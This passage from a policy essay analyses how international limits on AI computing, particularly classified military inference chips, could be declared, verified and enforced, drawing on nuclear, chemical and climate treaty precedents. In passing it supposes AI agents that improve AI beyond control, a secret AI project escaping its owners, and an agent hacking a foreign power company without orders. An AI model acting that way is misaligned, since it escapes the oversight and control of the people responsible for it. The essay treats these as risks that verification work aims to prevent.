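The parties could also declare their chips now and have them checked later. *Deferred Verification* (Podvig and Rodgers, 2017) proposed this approach for plutonium and enriched uranium. States would declare their whole stock, including the material in weapons, and inspectors would check the weapons material only when it left military use. The approach suits chips well because they become obsolete within several years. An agency could send its retired chips to a neutral warehouse, where inspectors would match their serial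 numbers to the original declaration without entering a classified site. However, intelligence agencies often shred old hardware in case it retains data, and shredded chips are hard to count. The check would also miss undeclared chips, because a state would not send them to the warehouse.

### Lists of sites and notice of expansions

A government could disclose the location of each site as well as the total. Washington and Moscow exchanged such lists for their nuclear forces for most of three decades. Under START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each gave the other the number and location of its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, and updated the data every six months. New START, in force from 2011, kept the six-monthly exchange and gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier. The public saw mainly totals, and the governments kept the details for each base between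 themselves.

New START also required advance notice of certain movements, as Perry and Zhukov explain in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). By early 2023 the United States and Russia had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications, or about six a day.

The treaty also provided for inspections, but the pandemic stopped them in March 2020 and they never resumed. For almost three years the two governments exchanged data without inspecting each other's bases, which is the closest thing to a test of disclosure alone. Satellites could still confirm much about silos and submarines, but not how many warheads were under each missile's nose cone. In early 2023 the US State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Help Net Security's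 *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the treaty expired in February 2026.

A rival looking at a data centre has much the same difficulty, since it can see the building and the cooling plant but not the chips. Small systems are also hard to cover. Perry and Zhukov point out that shorter-range nuclear warheads, which are small and highly mobile, largely stayed outside formal verification, although the US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Front-line servers would probably stay off a list of AI sites for similar reasons.

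Other parties can catch a lie more easily in a list of sites than in a total, because one satellite image of an unlisted site could be enough. But the host government may fear that the list will be used to choose targets, since data centres, unlike missile silos, are not built to survive an attack. Keeping the list confidential does little to help when the government receiving it is the likely attacker.

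A state would disclose less if it gave notice only of large expansions. It might warn the other parties a year before adding more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to its classified systems. Satellites can reliably find a new building large enough for that many chips, so the other parties could detect a failure to give notice. A government gives up little secrecy by giving notice when its plans are already public, as with the US Army's nine bases. The rule would have to cover purchases as well as construction, or an agency could replace old chips with much faster ones in the same building without giving notice. Notices would show growth but not the starting stock, so they could help enforce a cap only if the state had also declared a total.

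### Sealed declarations

A government can use cryptography to make a complete declaration without immediately handing over a list of targets. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored the idea for warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) then worked it out for North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons. The United States wanted a full declaration at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear it would guide an attack if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at once and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

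The commitment uses hashes, the short codes described earlier that change completely if anyone alters the underlying data. Suppose a state has four classified AI sites, and the record for the third reads "signals intelligence centre, 600 H100-equivalents", with its map coordinates. The state would seal its declaration and later open that one record as follows:

1. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the two together. This gives four hashes, *h₁* to *h₄*.
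2. It hashes them in pairs to get *h₁₂* and *h₃₄*, and then hashes those two together to get a single code, the root.
3. It publishes the root and keeps everything else secret.
4. Two years later it agrees to open the third record. It hands over that record and its random number, together with *h₄* and *h₁₂*.
5. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published root.

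With *H* for the hash function and *r₃* for the random number, the recipient calculates:

*h₃ = H(record 3, r₃)*

*h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)*

*root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)*

If the result matches the published root, the state has not changed the record since it made the commitment. Changing 600 chips to 500, for example, would produce a different root. The recipient learns nothing about the other three sites, because *h₄* and *h₁₂* can't practically be turned back into records.

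The random number stops a rival from hashing every plausible record and looking for a match, which would otherwise be feasible because a record contains only a place, a purpose and a number of chips. Philippe and colleagues also include a second random number, supplied by the other side, to prove that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

The full version of the scheme divides the map into a grid and gives every square its own record, including the empty ones. With squares about a mile on each side, North Korea would need 151,200 records, of which perhaps 100 to 200 would contain real sites. A similar grid for the mainland United States would need about 5 million. Opening one of those records would still take only 23 extra hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. Because each square has exactly one record, a state cannot file two versions for the same place and later open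 whichever suits it.

The grid also lets a state answer accusations. If a rival suspects a building, it sends the coordinates and the host opens that square. If the site is in the declaration, the rival has less reason to suspect a violation. If the square is empty, Philippe and colleagues expect a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. A state that refuses all inspectors could only repeat its denial. Because each answer reveals whether a classified site is there, the rival could also use accusations to gather intelligence, so the parties would need to limit how many each could make.

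Opening a square reveals its location, which is a problem for a government that wants to prove its national total while keeping the addresses secret. Perry and Zhukov use a form of zero-knowledge proof to show that hidden warhead records obey a treaty's rules. A similar proof could show that the chip counts in all the sealed records total less than the cap, without opening any of them.

A sealed list of AI sites would soon be out of date, because agencies keep buying and moving chips. Perry and Zhukov's system handles similar changes by giving each warhead a "passport", a chain of commitments in which every movement or repair adds a new entry linked to the last. The system can handle several updates a day, and its developers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. For AI chips, the state would have to publish updates on a fixed schedule, because otherwise their timing would reveal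 when it was expanding.

The passport scheme relies on the warhead inventories that the United States and Russia already keep. Perry and Zhukov expect these to be accurate, partly because an error could mean a lost nuclear weapon. Governments have less reason to keep equally careful records of servers. An honest state with poor records could therefore seal a declaration full of mistakes, and a forgotten server room would later look like cheating. A period for penalty-free corrections would help, though a cheating state could use it too.

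Cryptographers might also find a weakness in the hash function that would let others recover sealed information, or one that would let the host prepare two declarations with the same root and decide later which to open. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them is secure. Each side could contribute a function it trusts.

A matching root proves that a state has not changed its declaration, but the declaration may have been false from the start. Even then, the commitment preserves evidence of the lie. If a defector produces the real list ten years later, or a new government admits inspectors as Syria's did, anyone can see exactly what the old government left out. The risk of being exposed this way might deter a state that expects to open its records eventually, but not one that never intends to.

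Satellites could check a small part of a sealed declaration from outside. UNIDIR (2025) describes "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a unilateral commitment and proves compliance with public methods. For example, it could commit to a sealed list of empty missile silos, let a public random number generator pick some, and open their lids for satellites to photograph. AI data centres can't be opened to satellites in this way, so a state that promised to keep some of them switched off could at most invite others to look for heat from randomly chosen buildings.

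### Spending reports

The United Nations has asked its members for standardised reports on military spending since the early 1980s. The form divides spending among personnel, operations, procurement, construction and research. More than 120 states have reported at least once, but participation fell from a peak of about 80 states a year in the early 2000s to roughly 40 to 50, or about a quarter of the membership, in the late 2010s. The UN does not audit the reports. China began reporting in 2007, but outside estimates of its military spending are usually a third or more above its official budget.

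A state could add a line for AI computing to its published budget, but spending is a poor measure of inference. The United States publishes one yearly figure for its national intelligence programme, recently more than $70 billion. One per cent of that would buy about 23,000 H100s at $30,000 each, excluding the cost of servers, buildings and electricity. A shift of that size would not be noticeable in the published total.

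Spending reports therefore could not directly support any of the three forms of limit. At best they would be a rough check on a declared number of chips. A state that reported spending $5 billion on classified AI chips but claimed to own only 10,000 of them would need to explain the implied price of $500,000 per chip.

### Promises about use

The United States and China have exchanged several promises about military AI. None of them discloses how many chips either side's armed forces use.

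American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appears in a White House statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries in a similar non-binding pledge at a summit in Seoul (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*). The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits of 2026, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

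During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and a White House fact sheet both list these agreements. The Xinhua document adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

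The understanding reported from Shenzhen in November has a weaker basis, and it appeared in no written statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also spoke of "major military actions", which would leave out smaller ones. In China's account, reported by Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but his remark on AI did not mention military decisions. Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

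A state might go further and list its permitted uses of classified AI, with a promise such as that no classified system would help to design new AI models. The list could support a ban on certain uses, but other states could rarely show that the promise was false. Help Net Security contrasts this with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. An AI model gives off no comparable signal of what it will do. The article suggests starting with the amount of computation, which leaves a measurable footprint.

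A promise about use can still have some effect inside the country that makes it. Officials can cite it when they refuse an order, and insiders can point to it when they report a violation. But to show the other parties that it is keeping the promise, the state would have to prove a negative, which Harack and colleagues count among the main challenges in verifying AI agreements.

### Incident channels

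Governments could use an incident channel to tell each other about something that has already gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent on an American military network broke into a Chinese power company's computers without orders. Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident and that the agent had been shut down, and Beijing could compare the message with the power company's logs. Beijing would learn that the agent existed and roughly what it could do, but not how many chips it ran on.

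*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it is unclear what counts as an incident under the September agreement, or what each side would have to report. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify arrangements for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, though they might be able to after five years of serious effort. A communication channel also requires the other side to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

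A US–China line for AI accidents would not by itself support any limit, but it could later carry information that does. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which at first mainly sent notices of missile launches and later handled notifications under START and New START. The US–China line could similarly begin to carry notices of large expansions once both sides were used to it.

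### Review by a state's own institutions

A government that refuses foreign inspectors may already allow domestic oversight of its classified work. In the United States, the intelligence committees of Congress can demand classified information, and inspectors general can examine agencies from within. Cleared auditors could count the chips, read the logs and publish a one-line finding that the government was within its limit. They could check any of the three forms of limit, including a ban on certain uses, because they may be allowed to read prompts that are closed to foreigners.

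A rival has little reason to believe a state's own auditors, because they work for the government whose conduct is in question, and secrecy laws can silence them even when they know an official statement is false. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not lawfully say so in public. The public found out three months later from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

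A president can also replace the reviewers. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's. In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no independent body publishes audits of their classified programmes. Washington would therefore trust a Chinese certificate even less than Beijing would trust an American one.

Domestic auditors could still improve other disclosures. They could check the server rooms before the government publishes a sealed declaration and catch honest mistakes that might later look like cheating. A treaty could also require each state to give its auditors full access and protect them from dismissal. Other governments would notice if a state failed to do so, even without seeing classified documents.

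### Whether unchecked disclosure builds trust

Several analysts favour modest steps because the United States and China trust each other so little. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), would limit talks to exchanging technical best practices and avoid an arms-control-style deal. Scher and colleagues want a far stricter agreement, but they would also build up to it in stages. The history of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers supports this approach, since later treaties incorporated what began as a modest exchange of notices.

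The history of biological weapons suggests that declarations without inspections can mislead. In 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union took part while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The declarations had given honest members reason to think the convention was working better than it was.

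An inference limit could fail in the same way. Suppose two states each declare 60,000 classified H100-equivalents, but one hides another 30,000. The honest state holds back, believing they are equal, while its rival has 50% more capacity. The lie would do much less damage if the honest state treated the declaration only as a claim to test and kept planning for the extra 30,000 that it could not rule out from its supply accounts.

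The right view depends partly on what is disclosed. Intelligence agencies can test specific claims, such as a national total, a site list or a notice of expansion, so a large lie carries some risk. They have almost no way to test a statement that AI will always remain under human control. The US–China record so far consists almost entirely of such statements, so it offers little evidence on whether either government would disclose quantities honestly.

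A false American figure would also be easier to catch than a false Chinese one. Beijing could check American figures against contracts, lawsuits and leaks, while Washington would have to rely more on satellites and spies. If both countries disclosed the same kinds of figures, Beijing would therefore get the more reliable information, and American negotiators would have reason to ask for something extra, such as early notice of large chip purchases by the Chinese military.

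## How much uncovered military inference a limit could tolerate

An inference limit can leave some military chips uncovered and still work, but only if each state's total capacity, including uninspected chips, stays below the amount that could cause the harm the parties fear. How large the exemption can be therefore depends on which harm that is.

### The true ceiling

A military allowance is a fixed quantity of computing capacity that each state may keep undeclared or uninspected. The true ceiling, *T*, is the most that a state could run under the agreement:

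*T = L + M + U*

Here *L* is the declared limit, meaning the capacity that the state may openly use for the restricted activity. *M* is the military allowance. *U* is the capacity that could escape detection, including hidden chips and declared chips that do work the inspectors miss. If the harm needs a capacity of *K*, the limit works only if

*T < K*

Suppose the restricted activity is automated AI research, and *K* is the capacity at which AI agents could improve AI faster than anyone could control. Nobody has measured *K*, so the table uses two invented values, in H100-equivalents. The undetected amount is the 30,000 chips that a 3 per cent accounting error could hide in the earlier example.

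| | Harm needs 1 million | Harm needs 10,000 | Harm needs 10,000, no allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared limit, *L* | 700,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Military allowance, *M* | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Undetected, *U* | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| True ceiling, *T* | 780,000 | 82,000 | 32,000 |
| Result | Works, with 220,000 to spare | Fails by 72,000 | Fails by 22,000 |

If the harm needs a million chips, the allowance matters little. The limit would hold even if the state had hidden 100,000 chips, the top of the range that *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out. Negotiators who wanted a wider margin could lower the declared limit to 650,000 without changing the military allowance.

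If the harm needs only 10,000 chips, the allowance alone is five times too large, and no declared limit is strict enough to make up for it. Abolishing the allowance would not be enough, because the state could still have 30,000 hidden chips. Verifiers would have to get the number of undetected chips below 8,000. Scher and colleagues think that finding data centres of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000, and eight undetected sites of that size would reach the threshold. A state could also misuse its declared chips. If it has five million of them doing permitted work, running secret jobs on 0.2 per cent would use 10,000.

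One case may also become the other within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If *K* fell at that rate for inference, it would drop from a million to 50,000 in less than three years, and to 10,000 in just over four. An allowance that was harmless when the parties signed would then defeat the limit even if it had not grown. The parties could agree to shrink the allowance every year, but armed forces would have built their systems around it by then.

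A state can also make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. If the harm takes 10,000 chips running for a year, an allowance of 50,000 chips could do the same work in 73 days. If it takes a million chips running for a year, the same allowance would need 20 years.

Exemptions also add up. If each member has a military allowance of 50,000 chips, 20 allies have a million between them and can share work without moving hardware. Leaving out small clusters is also an exemption, though negotiators may not think of it as one. Scher and Thiergart discuss leaving out clusters too small for large training runs, but warn that advances in distributed training could let owners combine them. Owners can already combine small clusters for many inference jobs, and 3,125 exempt clusters of 16 chips each would equal one member's military allowance.

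Uncovered military chips should be measured by their absolute number rather than their share of the world's stock, because the absolute number determines what an owner can do. Scher and colleagues make this point about chips that predate an agreement, noting that even a small share can be a large number of chips. A defence ministry could still describe its 50,000 chips as negligible, since they are about 0.3 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated were running at the end of 2025.

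### Exemptions with and without a cap

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a capped exemption that lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin. Apart from small quantities, a member must make them at a single small facility that it declares and opens to inspectors. If all 193 members held a full tonne, the total would be about 0.3 per cent of the 72,304 tonnes that states once declared as weapons.

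One tonne is far too little for a long chemical war, the main harm the convention is designed to prevent, but it is plenty for terrorism. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin. The ceiling can't prevent such attacks, so governments have to rely on criminal law and guarded laboratories.

Inspectors can also check the permitted tonne, but they might not be able to check an AI allowance. If nobody can count the chips inside a military allowance, its cap can't be verified, and *M* could be any number. A usable allowance needs at least a count of the chips as they enter and leave, like the accounting for submarine fuel under Paragraph 14.

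Climate agreements show what happens when military exemptions have no cap. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments left emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of their national totals. They also reported fuel for international flights and shipping separately, which kept much of the fuel that armed forces burn abroad out of those totals. The United States had pressed for both exclusions. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no such exclusions, but governments have wide freedom in reporting military emissions, and many publish partial figures or none.

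In 2022 two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated that armed forces cause about 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, though poor reporting makes the estimate uncertain. An AI exemption of the same relative size would cover about 880,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly enough by itself to cause the harm that requires a million H100-equivalents.

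An uncapped exemption can also attract the activity that the agreement restricts elsewhere. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. The leading navies then competed in building large cruisers, until Britain, Japan and the United States agreed in 1930 to cap those as well.

With AI chips, a government could relabel civilian work as military without building anything new. Suppose an agreement caps civilian use at a million chips and exempts all military use. The defence ministry takes over the contracts for 200,000 chips that forecast weather, write software and plan deliveries. The machines and staff stay where they are, but companies can now add 200,000 civilian chips. Once they do, the country has 1.2 million chips and has broken no rule. The ministry could also hire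 an AI developer to do "defence research" on exempt chips and let the developer keep the results.

Capping the allowance at 50,000 would limit the gain from relabelling to that amount. The ministry could still move its payroll and unclassified translation onto civilian chips, which would free the whole allowance for the work it least wants others to see.

A cap on chips should count civilian and military chips toward one national total. Each chip that moves into the military category then lowers the civilian limit by one, so relabelling changes who controls the chip but not how many the country has. A single total doesn't help enforce a ban on certain uses, because a state would hide a forbidden project by moving it onto uninspected chips.

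### What would deter cheating

Verifiers do not have to catch every violation if the risk of getting caught is enough to put governments off. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. If detection wipes out the gain, the threat deters a state when

*p × F > (1 − p) × G*

At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 times the gain.

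That calculation favours the verifier, because a cheat may keep its gain even when caught. The standard inspection model, set out in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), assumes that it always does. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must then exceed the gain divided by the penalty, so at a 30 per cent chance of detection the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain.

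| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection wipes out the gain | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | Equal to the gain | 2 times |
| 80% | A quarter of the gain | 1.25 times |

For inference, the right column depends on what the hidden chips were doing. A secret translation service stops being useful when it closes, but if the chips found a weakness in a rival's encryption or a better way to train AI, the state keeps the discovery after inspectors seal the building. Daley makes the same point about training, where a verifier who finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model has "information, not a warning".

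Heavier penalties may also reduce cheating less than they seem to. In the standard model, the inspector chooses how often to inspect, and a higher penalty lets it inspect less often while deterring cheating equally well. The rate of cheating stays the same because it depends on the cost of an inspection compared with the reward for catching a violation. Governments that expect accusations to damage diplomatic relations will seldom make them, which fits the record of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of routine inspections each year, which would not need an accusation.

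### What penalty a great power would face

The United States and China can each veto binding sanctions at the UN Security Council, so any penalty would have to come from other states acting on their own. If a government valued its hidden capacity at $10 billion and had a 30 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $23 billion to deter it, or about 4 per cent of the two countries' goods trade in 2024. Trade restrictions could cause a loss of that size, although the country imposing them would lose money too. But if a government expected cheating to bring lasting military superiority, it might value the gain in trillions of dollars, and no plausible sanction would be large enough.

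Past penalties for breaking arms agreements have been mild. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. Until Moscow admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar, its main punishment was diplomatic trouble. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, and Russia kept the disputed missile.

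The most believable penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. In the model, a government that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own programme if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. The threat is credible because carrying it out is in that government's interest. But the cheat loses only the benefits of the agreement, so the threat is a weak deterrent to a state that never gained much from the agreement.

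It also works only while there is time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would at first need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Computing capacity doubles every six months throughout the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Gan calculates that the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, while doubling it would leave the two countries with no reason to sign.

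The example uses illustrative numbers for a pause in development, so its dates do not apply to an inference limit. The results' sensitivity to the resources that monitoring takes is more useful. Gan counts only those resources and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which may be the biggest drawback of monitoring a classified site. The prospects for covering military inference are therefore probably worse than in the model.

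Gan also finds that a detection chance of only about 32 per cent can be enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would escape detection about 68 per cent of the time. That might be tolerable for a limit meant to keep two armies roughly equal, but it is a poor basis for preventing a catastrophe that a single undetected violation could cause.

Fear of the technology could partly replace penalties in deterring secret AI projects. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a state as weighing its extra chance of winning the race against the extra risk of catastrophe. A government that thought a secret AI project might escape its control would see less to gain from one, even if it expected no punishment.

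The scenario *AI 2040* relies on a far larger penalty. Under its "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips, knowing that the other would retaliate in kind. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling a dispute before chips are destroyed. It adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might start the exchange to gain an advantage, and that governments would have to judge a dangerous advance in AI from the opinions of experts who often disagree, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of the scenario's authors replied that the arrangement, combined with open research, would be much better than the status quo, and invited critics to suggest a better one.

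Such a penalty is too big for most disputes over a military allowance. Washington would be unlikely to sacrifice its own data centres because China had 70,000 military chips instead of 50,000, and Beijing would know that. Daley prefers graduated consequences that a government could bring itself to use, such as closer inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. An allowance would also give each country a reason to hide as many military chips as possible, because if the exempt chips survived the threatened destruction, the country with more of them would come out ahead.

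### How much doubt is acceptable

Even if both governments accept the arithmetic, they may still disagree about how much evidence of compliance is enough. Daley describes a cycle in which a host's secrecy creates doubt and the doubt leads to demands for more access. Domestic politics completes this cycle, because officials and politicians who distrust the agreement use the doubt to insist on a higher standard of proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which strengthens the fear that made the host secretive. Daley had large training runs in mind, which are fairly visible. Inference on an air-gapped network is harder to see and closer to daily military operations, so the cycle would probably be stronger there.

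Daley discusses the standard of proof using Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher found that what counts as "adequate" verification depends on more than the quality of the instruments. Scientists can measure how small a signal an instrument detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real technical doubts to defeat an agreement they oppose for other reasons.

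Daley notes that neither number in the 1963 dispute over three or seven test-ban inspections a year came from a technical expert. Science could have done little to settle the choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would find the test 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. By the deterrence formula, the penalty would have to be about 16 times the gain with three inspections and 6 times with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections are plainly better than three, but a government could not use the formula to decide whether either is enough.

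An inference limit would raise a similar question about *U*, the capacity that could escape detection. The parties could tolerate it only if it stayed below *K − L − M*. With the earlier figures, that threshold is 250,000 chips if *K*, the number of chips the harm needs, is a million. If *K* is 10,000, the threshold is negative, and even perfect detection would be inadequate. The argument over adequate verification would therefore depend largely on *K*, the number for which there is the least evidence. An opponent could call the treaty unverifiable by insisting that 10,000 chips are dangerous, and a supporter could defend it by insisting that the harm needs a million.

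Daley's remedies would narrow this dispute but not end it. Researchers would test evasion methods that both sides had agreed on beforehand, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it, and report a range of uncertainty. Any new demand for access would then have to rest on tested evidence. The same approach could apply to *K*, for example through joint trials of how much inference a given model needs to speed up AI research. But each side would have reasons to conceal what its best models can do.

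A military allowance could weaken the cycle. If the most secret sites are exempt, the host has less to fear from inspections at its other sites and can open those sites more fully. It also has less reason to hide chips, since it may keep some legally. The parties would in effect accept a known amount of uncovered capacity to reduce the unknown amount. This trade makes sense if the harm requires a million chips, but not if 10,000 are enough.

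### Four ways to treat military inference

One option is to cover governments fully. Scher and colleagues would apply their training limit to military and intelligence sites, adapting inspections rather than exempting the sites. *AI 2040* goes further. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, all new and existing chips would go to data centres that both countries can audit, under rules meant to hold even if each expects the other to cheat at every opportunity. The checks would have to be detailed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the share of computing used for inference, reveal too little to rule out secret development. It adds that verification is especially demanding if military AI has no exemption.

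If the harm needs a million chips, full coverage requires access to the most secret sites just to lower the ceiling by 50,000 chips. Governments could get the same reduction by lowering the civilian limit. If the harm needs 10,000 chips, full coverage is essential, but it still fails unless verifiers can also find sites of around 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that an agreement could start with the largest sites, giving states 10 days to declare those above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. That order would work well if the harm needs a million chips, but if it needs only 10,000, the delay would mostly give a cheating state more time to hide its chips.

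**Exempting governments within a cap** has a strong precedent in the chemical convention's one-tonne rule, but no prominent published AI proposal recommends it. It is the most practical choice if causing the harm takes a million chips, provided the allowance has a set size, counts toward a national total and shrinks as algorithms improve. If the harm takes only 10,000 chips, the allowance would have to be a few thousand at most. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, with about 2,500 H100-equivalents by the earlier estimate, would use up much of the United States' allowance by itself.

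**Limiting only training** is also the position of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which covers military sites but lets them run existing models. Daley also considers training the best thing to monitor for now, because a large run is visible and produces evidence before the model is finished. The case for limiting only training is stronger than the ceiling formula first suggests, because a limit on inference is meant to keep *T* low, whereas a limit on training is meant to keep *K* high by preventing anyone from building a model that could do great harm with 10,000 chips. If the training limit succeeds, uncovered military inference matters much less.

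It has to come early, though, because a ban on new training does not restrict a model that an agency already has, whether the harm takes 10,000 chips or a million. The speed-up in AI research that METR measured at Anthropic in November 2026 suggests that training limits alone may not be enough for much longer.

**States could rely on intelligence and deterrence.** Some American strategists argue that governments already restrain one another this way, because each could sabotage a rival's most threatening AI project with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. This approach needs no inspectors or agreed allowance. It is plausible if the harm requires a million chips, which would draw about a gigawatt of power and be a large target. It is less plausible if ten thousand chips are enough, because they could be spread over ten ordinary-looking buildings, and a spy who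 found one would still have to learn what its chips were running before the work was finished.

Almost none of the four positions would work if very little hardware were enough to cause the harm. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* described a case in which researchers find an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments know of it. Each government could then run many such systems without the other noticing. The deal would last only if each was so convinced of the danger that it refused to run them even while suspecting that its rival might. The commenter thought this possible, but said it would take much stronger conviction than signing the agreement would.
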